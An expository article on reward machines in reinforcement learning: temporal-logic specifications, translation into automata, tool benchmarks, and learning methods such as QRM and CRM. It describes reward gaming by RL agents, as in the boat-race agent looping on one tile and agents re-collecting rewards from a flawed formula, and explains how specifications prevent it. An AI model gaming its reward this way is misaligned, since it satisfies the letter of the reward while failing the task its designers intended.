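# Automatic synthesis of reward machines from temporal logic specifications and environment abstractions

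## Reward machines, temporal logic and the problem of writing rewards

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that rewards a learning agent according to the history of events the agent has brought about. Reward machines are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward. People can write reward machines by hand, as they do other reward functions. Automatic synthesis instead computes the machine from a description of the task in a formal logic, sometimes together with a small model of the environment.

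### Learning from rewards

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the reward only on the step just taken, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent initially knows neither p nor r and has to learn about both by acting.

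A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a reward loses value with every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if ten steps later, so a policy earns more by finishing a task sooner.

In a small environment the agent can keep a table with one entry q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects the entry:

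q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) )

This is the Q-learning update, where the maximum is over the actions a′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the standard guarantee that tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. In large environments, a neural network replaces the table, and the guarantee no longer holds.

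All of this assumes a reward function, which somebody has to write, even for a robot in the real world. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the difficulty to confusing two purposes of the reward, which are to define what the agent should accomplish and to guide it while it learns. Rewards chosen to guide learning can end up defining the wrong task. Alechina and Logan give the example of a boat race in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, the opening lecture of a 2026 course. The designers gave the agent 3 points each time the boat entered an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, hoping that it would sail around the course, but the agent learned to move back and forth on one tile.

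### A task that depends on the past

Rewarding the agent only for finishing the task would fix the problem in the boat race. For many tasks, though, the current state doesn't show whether the agent has finished. The usual example is the office world, a grid of rooms in which the agent moves north, south, east or west. Some cells hold coffee, one holds mail, one is the office, and some hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent picks up coffee or mail by entering the cell that holds it. Its task is to bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration.

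If the state is the agent's position, a step from the corridor into the office has the same s, a and s′ whether or not the agent is carrying coffee. The reward r(s, a, s′) must therefore also be the same, even though the step completes the task only when the agent has coffee. If the reward is positive, the best policy is to walk straight to the office without getting coffee. If it is zero, delivering the coffee earns nothing. Adding a reward for entering the coffee cell doesn't help, since the agent can collect it again and again.

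For a task this simple, the designer could solve the problem by adding a variable "has coffee" to the state. For longer tasks, the designer has to work out which parts of the history matter and encode them without making the state space needlessly large. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that this takes considerable cleverness, and they proposed to automate it. The designer attaches rewards to formulas of a temporal logic about the past, such as a reward for delivering coffee that applies only if somebody asked for coffee earlier. Their algorithm then labels each environment state with a formula recording the relevant history. It relies on the fact that a statement about the past splits into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. For example, "there was coffee at some point" holds now if there is coffee now, or if the same statement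 held one step ago. The result is an ordinary MDP with more states, which standard methods can solve.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) later introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Since a programmer has already written the reward function, they saw little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They encoded the relevant history in an explicit state machine that the learning algorithm can inspect.

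### The machine and its run

A reward machine reads events from a fixed vocabulary P of propositions, rather than raw positions or camera images. Here the propositions are c (the agent is at a coffee cell), o (at the office) and d (on a decoration). A labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that hold as a result. In the 2018 paper, L depends only on the new state. Most later work lets it depend on the whole step, which makes it easier to name events such as a movement. Everything that follows assumes that L is correct, which may not be true with real sensors.

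Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u_I, Σ, t, r⟩, in the notation of Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u_I is the initial one.
- Σ is the event alphabet. Each event is a set of propositions, one possible output of L.
- t: U × Σ → U is the transition function, which gives the next machine state.
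- r: U × Σ → ℝ is the reward function, which gives the number the agent receives.

Automata theorists call such a device a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output on every transition. (The original definition is more general: the machine outputs a whole reward function over environment steps, and a machine that outputs plain numbers is a "simple" reward machine. The simple kind is enough for nearly everything below.)

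The 2018 machine for the coffee task has four states. In u₀ the agent has no coffee yet, in u₁ it has coffee, in u₂ it has broken a decoration, and in u₃ it has delivered the coffee.

| Machine state | Condition on the event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | no coffee, no decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | office | u₃ | 1 |
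| u₁ | no office, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | no office, decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | anything | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃ | anything | u₃ | 0 |

Suppose the agent passes through the office, finds coffee and then returns to the office, so the labels along its path are ∅, {o}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}. The machine starts in u₀ and stays there for the first three steps because none of their labels contains c or d. The first visit to the office therefore gives no reward. The fourth label, {c}, moves the machine to u₁, and the fifth leaves it there. The sixth, {o}, moves it to u₃ and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent had landed on a decoration at the fifth step, the machine would have moved to u₂, and the agent could not have received any reward after that.

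### Making the reward Markovian again

The two visits to the office earned different rewards, so relative to the environment's states the reward isn't Markovian. It becomes Markovian once the agent takes the machine's state into account. The product MDP has pairs (s, u) as its states, the same actions as before, and these transition probabilities:

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = t(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

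The reward for the step is r(u, L(s, a, s′)). The label and the machine's current state determine its next state, so the environment is the only source of randomness. Any policy on the pairs earns the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the machine attached, so every algorithm for ordinary MDPs applies unchanged. Q-learning keeps entries q(s, u, a) instead of q(s, a), so the agent can learn to head for the coffee from a given cell when the machine is in u₀ and for the office from the same cell when it is in u₁.

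Pairing each environment state with each machine state enlarges the state space. A grid of 100 cells with a four-state machine gives 400 pairs, and a machine with a thousand states gives 100,000. A machine with finitely many states can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions can describe. Regular expressions can describe sequences, loops, conditions and safety rules, but not unbounded counting, such as tracking how many times the agent has visited a cell.

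### Temporal logic

The machine above is explicit, but one has to trace its edges to find out what task it encodes. A temporal formula is closer to the English sentence. Linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). A formula is true or false at a position in a run, where a run is a sequence of sets of propositions, exactly what a labelling function produces. There are four main operators:

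- X φ, "next": φ holds at the following position. X o: the agent will be in the office one step from now.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that. (¬o) U c: the agent stays out of the office until it reaches coffee, and it does reach coffee.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position. F c: the agent gets to the coffee at some point.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later position. G ¬d: the agent never steps on a decoration.

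F φ is defined as "true U φ" and G φ as "¬F ¬φ", so "next" and "until" are the only basic temporal operators needed. Most of the operators' usefulness comes from nesting them. F (c ∧ F o) requires coffee and then, at that moment or later, the office. One repair that Alechina and Logan offer for the boat race includes G (up → X ((¬up) U right)), which requires a boat on the "up" arrow to leave it and reach the "right" arrow before coming back. This rules out moving back and forth over one tile.

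Standard LTL describes infinite runs, which suits tasks without an end, such as G F a, "visit location a again and again, forever". Training usually proceeds in episodes that stop, so much of the work on reward machines uses LTLf, the same language read over finite runs. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, is the standard reference for LTLf. Reading a formula over finite runs can change its meaning. On a finite run, G F a requires only that a hold at the last position, because no later positions exist at which "eventually a" could be satisfied. X φ is false at the last position for any φ, since there is no next position. LTLf therefore also has a "weak next", which is true there.

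Two kinds of LTL formula are easier to handle than the rest because finitely many steps can be enough to settle whether they hold. A formula is safe if every violation shows up in a finite "bad prefix" that no continuation can repair. For example, G ¬d is safe because breaking one decoration violates it permanently. A formula is co-safe if every success shows up in a finite "good prefix" that no continuation can undo. F (c ∧ F o) is co-safe because nothing the agent does after delivering can violate it.

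The full office task, G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o), is neither of these over infinite runs, because an agent that has delivered may still break a decoration later, and one that hasn't may still deliver. On a finite run, whether the agent has satisfied the formula is known once the episode ends.

Formulas can also reward unintended behavior. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues write the coffee task in LTLf with an extra clause requiring that, after the agent has picked up coffee, it be in the office only at the final position of the history. The clause is needed because the agent receives the reward at every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. Without it, a completed delivery would keep satisfying the formula, so an agent that had delivered once could stand still and collect 1 per step.

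### What goes wrong by hand

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, call writing a machine for a non-trivial task "challenging and prone to errors". Even the coffee machine omits a condition. Its edge from u₁ to u₃ gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, even if there is also a decoration there. The 2020 version requires "office and no decoration". The omission did no harm in the published grid, where no cell contains both, but a similar mistake could do harm in a hand-drawn machine with dozens of edges, which has many places to make one.

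Needless ordering is harder to spot, because the agent still completes the task. For example, an agent must bring both coffee and mail to the office, and the designer writes "coffee, then mail, then office". The agent starts at position 0 in a straight corridor, with mail at 2, coffee at 8 and the office at 12. It could pick up both on its way and finish in 12 steps. But this machine doesn't register mail until the agent has coffee, so the agent has to walk to 8, back to 2 and then on to 12, which takes 24 steps. With γ = 0.9, its return drops from about 0.31 to about 0.09. More training won't help, because Q-learning converges to the best policy for the machine it is given, and as Varricchione and colleagues point out, that policy needn't be the best one for the task. Q-learning is only guaranteed to find the best policy for the task if the machine allows every way of completing it.

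Allowing every way of completing the task quickly becomes laborious. The 2018 paper includes a machine for collecting coffee and mail in either order, which needs five states: nothing yet, coffee only, mail only, both, and delivered. With k items in any order, the machine has to record which ones the agent already holds, which takes 2ᵏ states before delivery. Ten items require 1,024 such states, too many to draw reliably by hand.

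### Two kinds of input

A program can build the machine instead, and the result depends on the program's input. The simpler input is a specification alone, such as an LTLf formula, which existing software can turn into an automaton and then into a reward machine. No one has to model the environment, but the machine contains only the structure in the formula. In a crafting game where the agent has to make a bridge, for example, the formula F bridge is correct and hard to get wrong. It yields a two-state machine that gives no reward until the bridge exists, so the agent gets no credit for gathering wood. A writer who wants to reward intermediate steps has to put them into the formula, which may bring back the needless order.

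The other option adds an abstraction, a small high-level model of the environment whose actions stand for long sequences of real ones. For the bridge, it would record that wood and iron make a bridge at the factory, and that wood and grass make one at the toolshed. The goal can then be as short as "have a bridge", and a planning algorithm works out which steps are needed and which must come before others. Similarly, a model checker (a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model) can find a joint strategy for a team of agents. Somebody must still write the abstraction by hand, and it can be wrong too, but the same abstraction serves every task in that environment, whereas a handwritten machine serves only one. A third line of research learns the machine from the agent's own experience, without a specification or an abstraction.

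## Translating a temporal formula into a reward machine

Camacho and colleagues turn formulas into reward machines in two steps. The first converts each formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects a finite sequence of events. The second runs the automata side by side and gives a reward whenever one of them accepts. Software for the first step already existed, and the second can be written in four lines of mathematics. The first step requires nearly all of the computation.

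### Attaching rewards to formulas

The input is a reward specification, a set of pairs {(r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ)} in which each rₖ is a number and each φₖ is a formula. After every step, each formula is true or false of the whole sequence of labels so far, read as if the run had just ended. The agent receives the sum of the rewards whose formulas are true:

R(τ) = Σₖ rₖ · 1(τ ⊨ φₖ)

Here τ is the history up to that step, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

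Because a formula is evaluated after every step, it can give its reward many times. The pair (1 : G ¬d) gives 1 at every step until the agent breaks a decoration, and nothing afterward. The pair (−1 : F d) gives −1 at the first breakage and at every later step, even if the agent never touches another decoration. To penalize only the steps where a breakage occurs, the writer can use F (d ∧ last), where "last" is an LTLf abbreviation that is true only at the final position of a run. Every step is the final position of the history up to that step, so this formula holds exactly at the steps whose label contains d.

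### From the formula to an automaton

A DFA is a tuple ⟨Q, Σ, q₀, δ, Acc⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is an alphabet of events, q₀ is the initial state, δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, and Acc is the set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last event. A reward machine has the same structure, except that it outputs numerical rewards instead of marking states as accepting.

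One way to build the DFA is to use formulas as states, where each state describes what the rest of the run has to satisfy. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, do this with rules that split a formula into a part about the present and a part about the future:

- F α holds if α holds now, or if F α holds from the next position.
- G α holds if α holds now and either the run ends here or G α holds from the next position.
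- α U β holds if β holds now, or if α holds now and α U β holds from the next position.

This mirrors how Bacchus and colleagues split statements about the past. Reading a label settles the part of the formula about the present, and the remaining part becomes the next state. On their own, the rules can keep producing longer formulas. The construction keeps the number of states finite by treating two formulas as the same state if propositional logic alone shows that they are equivalent, as with G b and G b ∨ (F a ∧ G b).

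The coffee task shows how this works. The formula of Camacho and colleagues is essentially this:

G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o) ∧ G (c → G (o ↔ last))

The first two clauses are the office task as before. The third requires an agent that has coffee to be in the office at the final position and at no earlier one. (Coffee and office are in different cells, so no label contains both c and o.)

If the first label is ∅, nothing changes. The agent still has to avoid decorations, still needs coffee, and hasn't triggered the third clause. The label {o} changes nothing either, so visiting the office without coffee leaves the automaton where it was. After {c}, the second clause shrinks to F o, and the third becomes G (o ↔ last) without any condition. Any label containing d makes G ¬d false for good. Continuing in this way gives four states:

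| State | What the rest of the run has to satisfy | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | the whole formula | no |
| q₁ | G ¬d ∧ F o ∧ G (o ↔ last) | no |
| q₂ | false (no continuation can help) | no |
| q₃ | nothing, as long as the run ends here | yes |

From q₁, the label {o} leads to q₃. The agent is in the office, and "o ↔ last" holds if the run stops there. Any further event moves the automaton from q₃ to q₂, because the office visit was then not at the last position.

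These states correspond to those of the handwritten coffee machine, and the translation adds the condition missing from that machine's 2018 version. The label {o, d} leads from q₁ to q₂ because G ¬d applies at every position without having to be repeated on each edge.

### From automata to a machine

Suppose the first step has produced a DFA for each of the n formulas, with a superscript (k) marking the parts of the k-th one. The reward machine then has these components:

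- U = Q⁽¹⁾ × … × Q⁽ⁿ⁾
- u_I = (q₀⁽¹⁾, …, q₀⁽ⁿ⁾)
- t(u, σ) = (δ⁽¹⁾(u⁽¹⁾, σ), …, δ⁽ⁿ⁾(u⁽ⁿ⁾, σ))
- r(u, σ) = Σₖ rₖ · 1( δ⁽ᵏ⁾(u⁽ᵏ⁾, σ) ∈ Acc⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Each state of the reward machine lists the current state of every automaton. An event updates all the automata at once, and the machine outputs the sum of the rewards for those that end up in an accepting state. The sum uses the states after the event, so the agent receives its reward on the step that completes the task.

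With the single pair (1 : coffee formula), the machine has the four states in the table, a reward of 1 on the edge from q₁ to q₃, and a reward of 0 on every other edge. No reward can follow q₂ or q₃, so merging them would not change the rewards. Keeping them separate distinguishes success from failure, which is useful, for instance, when deciding whether to end an episode.

Suppose a second pair gives a reward of 1 for delivering mail, with the same formula except that m (the agent is at the mail) replaces c. The machine then has up to 4 × 4 = 16 states. If the agent picks up both items and then enters the office, both automata accept on the same step and the agent receives 2. If it delivers the coffee first, it receives 1 and can still earn the other 1 by delivering the mail later.

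Two theorems support the construction. The first is that the machine and the specification give the same reward after every possible history. Because the first step is correct, the k-th automaton is in an accepting state after a sequence of labels exactly when φₖ is true of that sequence, so the machine adds rₖ exactly when the specification does. Every policy therefore has the same return under both, and the same policies are optimal. The proof does not depend on the environment's probabilities, the learning algorithm, or whether the formula expresses what its writer intended.

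The second theorem bounds the machine's size. If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine needs at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. It needs at most 2ⁿ different outputs, because each output is the sum of some subset of the rewards. The bound on states is often loose. In the example with coffee and mail, two of the 16 combinations can never occur, because an office visit that delivers one item also delivers the other if the agent is holding it. Merging q₂ with q₃ in each automaton leaves nine combinations. Growth is still exponential in the number of pairs, and ten four-state automata give a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million states.

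### Getting paid twice

Without the third clause of the coffee formula, the agent is rewarded repeatedly, as described earlier. After a delivery, the remaining formula is only G ¬d, so the automaton stays in its accepting state as long as the agent avoids decorations.

If the agent in the previous section's run stands still in the office after delivering the coffee on the sixth step, its return with the clause is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without the clause, the discounted rewards counted from the delivery add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10 if the run never ends, so the return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9.

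Omitting the clause does little harm if coffee is the only task, since the agent still does best by delivering quickly, but with several tasks it can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has to deliver mail and coffee one after the other, and both deliveries take equally long. Mail is worth 5, with its clause in place, and coffee is meant to be worth 1, so the agent should start with the mail. If the writer forgot the clause for coffee, the coffee is effectively worth 10 and the agent starts with that instead. Theorem 1 still holds, because the machine reproduces the faulty specification exactly.

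Another remedy is to stop the run. In *Lecture 2* of their 2026 course, Alechina and Logan define a "task completion" machine with terminal states. It gives a reward of, for example, 1 on reaching an accepting terminal state and −∞ on reaching a rejecting one, and learning stops in either case. This makes the clause unnecessary for a single task, but with several pairs the first completed task would end the run for the others. Also, if the −∞ is taken literally and every policy has some chance of breaking a decoration, then every policy has an expected return of −∞, and the agent can't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one.

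The problem is easier to see in past-time LTL, which replaces "next" and "until" with "yesterday" and "since" and is evaluated at the end of the history. Camacho and colleagues also give the coffee task in this form, requiring that the agent is in the office now, has had coffee, has never been on a decoration, and did not already have coffee at any earlier visit to the office. This formula describes the moment of reward directly, without "last", but it still needs the condition on earlier visits to prevent the agent from collecting the reward again.

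### Which languages translate

The second step uses only the automata, so it works for any language that has a translation into DFAs, and one specification can mix several languages. Camacho and colleagues list the following:

- safe and co-safe LTL;
- LTLf;
- past-time LTL;
- LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces), which can describe sequences with regular expressions, and LTL-RE, which can express the same things in a friendlier syntax;
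- regular expressions themselves;
- parts of TLA+, a language for designing and verifying concurrent systems, and of Golog, a programming language for agents.

DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages. LDLf and regular expressions can express all of these, but LTLf can express only some. For example, no LTLf formula can express that the agent has picked up coffee an even number of times, although a two-state DFA can check this.

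Full LTL is missing from the list because its formulas describe infinite runs. For example, G F a means "visit a again and again, forever". However many times an agent has visited a so far, it may or may not keep doing so. No finite history can show whether the formula holds, so there is no step at which a DFA could accept. Automata for full LTL, called ω-automata, accept an infinite run based on what happens repeatedly in it, such as whether it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A reward machine can copy the states and transitions of such an automaton, but the acceptance rule doesn't determine what reward the agent should receive at each step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines below both LTL and ω-automata in expressiveness. Rewarding infinite runs requires other constructions, which have their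 own guarantees.

How much this excludes depends on what people want to specify. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) classifies several published collections of LTL formulas. In one well-known set of 55 patterns, 37 were safe, one was co-safe, and two combined both kinds. The other 15 need more general automata. These patterns come from software verification, where the typical requirement is that nothing bad happens, so the proportions may differ in tasks for learning agents.

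### What the automaton can cost

In the worst case, the size of the DFA for an LTLf formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same event. The other comes from making that automaton deterministic, since each DFA state represents a set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in.

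The construction with formulas as states gives the same bound. Every state is a Boolean combination of subformulas of the original formula. With m subformulas, there are 2ᵐ ways to assign them true or false, and so 2^(2ᵐ) logically distinct combinations. The short office formula G ¬d ∧ F (c ∧ F o) has nine subformulas, so the bound is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, but the resulting DFA has four states.

Some short formulas require large automata. For example, "a was true exactly nine steps before the end" is F(a ∧ X⁹ last) in LTLf, where X⁹ stands for nine nested "next" operators. To evaluate this formula after every step, the automaton has to record whether a was true at each of the last ten positions, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With nineteen steps instead of nine, it takes more than a million. Even the smallest DFA for each formula has that many states, so no software can do better. Tasks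 like "get coffee, then go to the office" need far less memory, since the automaton only has to record which stage the agent has reached.

A large automaton is hard to compute, and it also makes learning harder because the agent has to learn in the product MDP, which grows with the automaton. Alechina and Logan point out that the double exponential blow-up carries over to the product.

Past-time LTL translates into a smaller DFA than LTLf in the worst case. Camacho and colleagues put both in the same double-exponential class, but *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) showed that a single exponential is enough. A DFA state only has to record which subformulas are true of the history so far, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes how each new event updates that set. With m subformulas there are at most 2ᵐ such sets, or 512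 when m is nine.

The saving is available only to people who write the property in past-time LTL from the start. Artale, Geatti and colleagues, in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, proved that some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in LTLf than in past-time LTL, and that the reverse holds for others. Converting an existing LTLf formula may therefore cancel the whole saving. Past-time formulas are often natural for rewards anyway, because a reward always depends on what has already happened.

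The number of labels is a separate difficulty. With p propositions there are 2ᵖ possible labels, and each state needs a transition for every one of them. Twenty propositions give more than a million labels. Duret-Lutz and colleagues note that this "alphabet explosion" always happens, whereas the double exponential arises only in the worst case. They store the transitions as decision diagrams, which test one proposition at a time and end at the name of the next state. A diagram skips propositions that make no difference, and different states share identical parts of their diagrams.

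### Tools and their speed

Most current tools avoid building the large automaton in one step. *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions* (2024) attributes the success of two of them, Lisa and Lydia, on large formulas to a compositional method, which splits the formula, translates the pieces and combines their automata. It can also minimise the intermediate automata, merging states that behave identically before further combination multiplies their number.

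Camacho and colleagues provide a good example for this in their formula for making a bridge, where w is getting wood, i is getting iron and f is using the factory:

F (w ∧ F f) ∧ F (i ∧ F f)

Each half gives a DFA with three states: the agent needs the material, has it and needs the factory, or is done. Combining the two DFAs gives nine states. An agent that has wood but no iron still has to get iron and then use the factory, whether or not it has already used the factory. Merging equivalent states like these leaves five: nothing yet, wood only, iron only, both, and finished.

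Several free programs perform the translation. The *LTLf2DFA* tool from whitemech takes a formula in LTLf or past-time LTL and returns a minimal DFA. It also runs on a website. Spot's *ltlf2dfa* can translate a formula directly or in pieces. It marks transitions rather than states as accepting, which suits reward machines because their rewards are also on transitions. Putting r on every accepting transition and 0 on the rest gives a reward machine for the pair (r : φ).

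Duret-Lutz and colleagues tested the speed of this approach on 1,397 problems from a yearly competition, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The measured times include a second stage, in which the program decides whether a controller can enforce the formula, so they are upper bounds on translation time. The version that builds the complete DFA first solved 1,360 problems, compared with 1,208 for Lisa and 1,142 for Lydia. Some of that lead comes from first splitting problems into independent parts, which the other tools don't do. On the 120 hardest problems, this version solved 85, Lisa 34 and Lydia 35.

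Preprocessing does not help with one family of problems, which describes counters of increasing size, so this family gives a cleaner comparison. At size 10, the new program took 0.36 seconds and Lydia took 129 seconds. Better engineering has made much larger problems solvable, but there is still a limit. Above size 10, each increase of one in size multiplied the new program's time by between two and four. It needed almost eight minutes at size 17 and ran out of memory at size 18.

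A program can also build only the states it needs. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes this technique for synthesis, where the program computes the next formula only when needed and may find its answer before building the whole automaton. In learning, the agent's software can likewise rewrite the formula after each step using the new label, so it builds only the states the agent has reached. This doesn't help learning methods that use the whole machine at once.

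Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, think these limits matter for the tasks people give to agents. They observe that practical examples of learning from LTL mostly involve simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another, and that reward machines built from LTL face the same limits. Their alternative replaces the automaton with a record of whether each part of the formula is true, false or still undecided. They have a prototype but have not yet run large experiments. Published tasks could also be simple because long tasks are hard to learn even when the reward machine is small.

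### What a short formula leaves out

The formula "F bridge" does not have this problem because its machine has only two states. The translation is instant and correct, but the machine is of very little use to an agent that doesn't yet know how to build a bridge.

Suppose the agent uses Q-learning and every entry in its table starts at 0. Until it builds its first bridge, every reward is 0, so every update replaces 0 with 0 + α · (0 + γ · 0 − 0), which is 0. The agent might gather wood and iron a thousand times and learn nothing. To get its first reward, it has to collect the right materials and then use the factory, all by chance.

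The five-state machine for the longer bridge formula also gives its only reward at the end, so by itself it doesn't help the agent finish its first bridge. But it has separate states for having wood, having iron and having both, which a learning algorithm can use. Reward shaping, for example, adds small rewards for progress through the machine. The two-state machine has no intermediate states, so shaping could only reward finishing the bridge.

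Those extra states exist because someone who knew the recipe wrote it into the formula. In the version of the game where wood and grass also make a bridge at the toolshed, an agent that uses this second recipe earns no reward under the longer formula unless the writer adds the recipe by hand. Every other object in the game would require the same work. A translator cannot derive the need for wood from "F bridge" alone, because it is a fact about the environment.

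## How learning algorithms use the machine's structure

Plain Q-learning on the product MDP benefits little from the bridge machine's intermediate states, because it learns about every pair of environment state and machine state separately. An agent that has learned the route to the factory when it has only wood must learn the same route again for when it has wood and iron. This is wasteful, since the agent's software contains the whole machine and can compute what an event would have done in any machine state.

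### One experience, several updates

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, which produces the label σ = L(s, a, s′). For every machine state ū, including those the machine is not in, the functions r and t give the reward and the next machine state that would have followed. The software can therefore make a Q-learning update for every ū in U:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · ( r(ū, σ) + γ · max q(s′, t(ū, σ), a′) − q(s, ū, a) )

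In the coffee machine example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every table entry starts at zero. An agent without coffee walks right from corridor cell x into the office, so the label is {o}.

| Machine state ū | Reward | Next state | New q(x, ū, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (the real one) | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | 1 | u₃ | 0.5 · (1 + 0.9 · 0) = 0.5 |
| u₂, broke a decoration | 0 | u₂ | 0 |
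| u₃, delivered | 0 | u₃ | 0 |

Plain Q-learning makes only the first of these updates, which changes no values. Later the agent, still without coffee, walks right from cell w into x. The label is ∅, so u₁ transitions to itself, and q(w, u₁, right) becomes 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.225. The table now has positive values for the last two steps of the delivery, although the agent has never held coffee.

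Toro Icarte and colleagues published two versions of this idea. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), from 2018, keeps a separate q-function for each machine state. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), from their later paper, keeps a single q-function that takes the machine state as one of its inputs. After each real step, CRM gives the learner one experience per machine state, all but one of them hypothetical. When the q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates.

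CRM works with any off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, could not use QRM or CRM with the popular algorithms PPO and A2C, which learn only from the current policy's recent experience. *About Time* (2025) extends CRM's approach to machines with clocks by generating experiences for other clock readings, and reports significantly higher returns in two small test environments.

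### Why both converge, and what networks lose

When Q-values are stored in a table, both methods keep Q-learning's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. The standard proof requires each experience to occur with the right probability. In the product MDP, the probability of moving from (s, ū) to (s′, ū′) is p(s′ | s, a), whatever ū is. The real environment produces the s′ in each hypothetical experience with exactly that probability, so hypothetical experiences meet the proof's requirement just as real ones do.

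This requires the environment to behave the same way in every machine state. If a robot moved more slowly while carrying coffee, and s did not record the coffee, then steps taken without coffee would give wrong updates for u₁. Plain Q-learning on the pairs would still be correct, because u records the coffee.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, because each update also changes the estimates for other states, and training can diverge. QRM and CRM also stop being equivalent, since QRM trains one network per machine state and CRM trains one for all of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared them in the water world, a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a given order. The two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units, whereas QRM used small networks with six layers of 64. CRM is much easier to implement and extends to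 continuous actions, but the same group found it unclear how to apply QRM to them.

Both methods take more computing time because each step triggers one update per machine state. With CRM, a training run took 12 seconds instead of 2.5 in the office world, and 49 minutes instead of 1.3 in a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks. The updates can run in parallel, but a machine with a thousand states still requires a thousand updates per step.

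How much CRM helps depends on the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. When the robot reaches one point while trying to reach the other, CRM can use that experience to learn the other half of the lap. In a second task, the robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and it received the large reward only at the fifth. CRM helped only a little and unreliably in this task. Until the robot reaches the fifth marker, none of its experience would have earned the large reward in any machine state.

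HRM did best on the second task. It is a hierarchical method that trains a separate policy for each edge of the machine and gives that policy a bonus for taking the edge. HRM often learns fastest at first. But its policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee, even if another cup is closer to the office, so HRM can converge to a suboptimal route even with tabular learning.

### Learning the environment only once

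Because p(s′ | s, a) doesn't depend on the machine state, an algorithm can also estimate these probabilities directly, once for all machine states, and then plan with the estimates. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) do this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, QR-Max, treats an action as known after 39 tries in a given environment state and assumes the best about everything unknown, so the agent explores. With 100 cells and four actions, it needs at most 15,600 samples of the environment. Learning separately for each state of a four-state machine could take 62,400.

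The experiments measured how many steps each method took to reach a policy statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one. QR-MaxRM is the version given the reward machine, and R-Max is an older algorithm that explores in the same way but learns about each pair of states separately.

| Grid | QRM | R-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 162,040 | 49,759 | 4,150 |
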